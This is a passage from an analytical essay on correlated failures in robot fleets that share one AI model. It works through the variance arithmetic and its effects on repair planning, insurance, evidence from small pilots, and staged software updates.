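2. The failure correlation is the covariance of two robots' scores divided by p(1 − p), so their covariance is ρp(1 − p).
3. The variance of the total is the sum of all N variances and the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With independent failures, the part in square brackets equals 1. It reaches 2 when N is about 1/ρ, and in larger fleets correlation contributes more than half of the variance. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a day's total typically lies from the average. These are the results if each robot fails on one day in 1,000 and the correlation is 0.01:

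| Robots | Expected failures a day | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 316 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when failures are rare. If one robot fails, the chance that another particular robot fails on the same day rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

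The value of 0.01 is an assumption. The correlations of about 0.43 and 0.15 calculated from *VLA-REPLICA* can't replace it, because they describe policies attempting matching scenes, and robots at work usually encounter different ones. At 0.01, correlation would already dominate among the theme park's 300 robots, but if the real value were 0.0001, it would dominate only above about 10,000 robots, which is probably more than any group of humanoids now working alone on one checkpoint.

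The correlation also doesn't have to be the same for every pair of robots. If all robots have the same failure rate, the formula works with the average correlation over all pairs. That average depends on where the robots are as well as what software they run.

### The same correlation can mean very different days

A maker needs to know more than ρ and the standard deviation to decide what to prepare for. The next table describes three fleets of 100,000 robots. In each, a robot fails on average one day in 1,000, the average correlation is about 0.01, and the standard deviation is about 316 failures a day.

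| Cause of the correlation | Ordinary day | Bad day | How often bad days occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very rare trigger reaches every robot | About 99 failures | 100,000 failures | Once in about 270 years |
| A trigger makes about 3% of the fleet fail | About 68 failures | About 3,250 failures | One day in 100 |
| Robots work at 100 large sites, and all 1,000 at a site fail together | No failures | 1,000 failures, rarely more | About one day in ten |

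The fleet with large sites needs repair crews that can handle 1,000 robots at once, and those crews will get frequent practice. The fleet that fails as a whole once in 270 years might never need such a crew, but if people depended on its robots for care, they would need another way to get help on the day it failed.

The variance formula also counts all failures equally, whether a robot stops and waits or pours drain cleaner into a cup. A serious estimate would need separate values of p and ρ for each kind of failure.

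### Correlated failures and insurance

Insurers normally benefit from size because independent losses average out. At the failure rate used above, a fleet of 1,000 robots would average 365 failures a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is 19, or 5% of the average. For a fleet of 100,000, it is only 0.5% of the average, so an insurer could predict the larger fleet's losses much more accurately.

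With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 17% of the yearly average for both fleets, so adding 99,000 robots barely reduces the relative variation in the insurer's yearly losses. This calculation assumes that one day's failures don't affect the next day's. If a faulty update stayed in the fleet for weeks, the yearly losses would vary even more.

An insurer could respond by covering robots that run on different models, but this helps only if their failures are less correlated. It could also limit how much it pays for any single event, which would leave the rest of the loss with the operator or the people harmed. Insurers' losses could provide a test of the sceptic's claim that different bodies keep failures independent. If the claim is right, an insurer covering many makers' robots on one model should see its losses become steadier as it adds customers.

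### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

An operator with a small pilot is unlikely to see robots fail together. Ten robots form only 45 pairs. At the failure rate used above, some pair would fail on the same day about once in 61 years if failures were independent, and about once in five or six years if they had a correlation of 0.01. If these coincidences involve one pair at a time, the chance of a year without any is roughly 98% in the first case and 84% in the second, so such a year is only weak evidence that failures are independent.

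A thousand robots form nearly 500,000 pairs, so anyone with all the records would soon notice frequent small clusters of failures. The clusters are harder to notice if the fleet is spread over a hundred pilots and each customer sees only ten robots. The maker may not see the whole pattern either if contracts restrict data sharing.

Even a large fleet can run for decades without a rare mass failure. If an event that stops every robot happens once in 270 years on average, there is about a 90% chance of seeing none in 30 years. More frequent mass failures show up sooner, but a year without one is still consistent with a rate as high as about one every four months, at the usual 95% confidence level.

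Repeated failures are also harder to notice in small fleets. Suppose a shared semantic error occurs on average once in 10 million hours of robot work. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would have a 31% chance of making the error at least once in a year, but only a 5% chance of making it at least twice. A fleet of 100,000 would make it about 36 times a year.

Sceptics can argue that small fleets limit the harm for now, but then they can't also treat the few incidents in those fleets as good evidence that failures are independent. The larger robotaxi fleets have already had mass stoppages and repeated errors.

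### Can monitoring and staged updates keep up?

The best reply to these worries is that larger fleets also produce more data, which helps their makers find faults. In a staged update, which uses this advantage, the maker installs new software on a few robots first, watches them, and updates the rest only if nothing goes wrong.

If an update has a fault that makes each robot fail about once in 1,000 days, and the maker tests it on 1% of the fleet for a week, the chance of seeing the fault depends on the fleet's size. In a fleet of 1,000, the test uses ten robots and has a 7% chance of revealing the fault. In a fleet of 100,000, it uses a thousand robots and has a 99.9% chance. These figures assume that the test robots encounter the conditions that trigger the fault independently of one another. If they all work in one warehouse, the maker may learn little about other places, even from many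 hours of testing.

The small maker could test on half its robots instead, which would raise the chance to 97%. But if the fault is dangerous, half the fleet would carry it during the test. Larger fleets therefore have an advantage in testing, provided the maker spreads its test robots over many sites.

Staged updates work less well against some of the faults that matter most. A week of testing in June won't show how robots respond to snow, and it probably won't include a citywide blackout. A misreading already in the foundation model may be in both the old and the new software, so comparing the two would not expose it. Makers also have to recognise a failure before they can count it, and filling a cup with the wrong liquid may not trigger an alert even if dropping the cup does.

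Quick fixes also have limited benefit. A larger fleet will reach its tenth failure sooner, so the maker may discover the fault earlier, but engineers still need time to write and test a repair. Waymo took 18 days to get its school bus fix into every affected car after deciding to release it early. If each robot with a fault fails once in 1,000 days on average, a fleet of 1,000 would have about 18 more failures in that time, and a fleet of 100,000 would have about 1,800. The maker can reduce this number by returning to the old software if it is safe, or by switching off the affected function if nobody urgently needs it.

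Improving reliability has a similar limit. If a maker cuts each robot's failure rate from one day in 1,000 to one in 100,000 while its fleet grows from 1,000 robots to 100,000, it can still expect one failure a day. But if the correlation stays at 0.01, the standard deviation of that daily count rises from 3.3 to about 32, because the failures come in larger groups. The correlation might well fall if engineers fix shared faults first, but it could rise if they mostly fix control errors, which robots are less likely to share.
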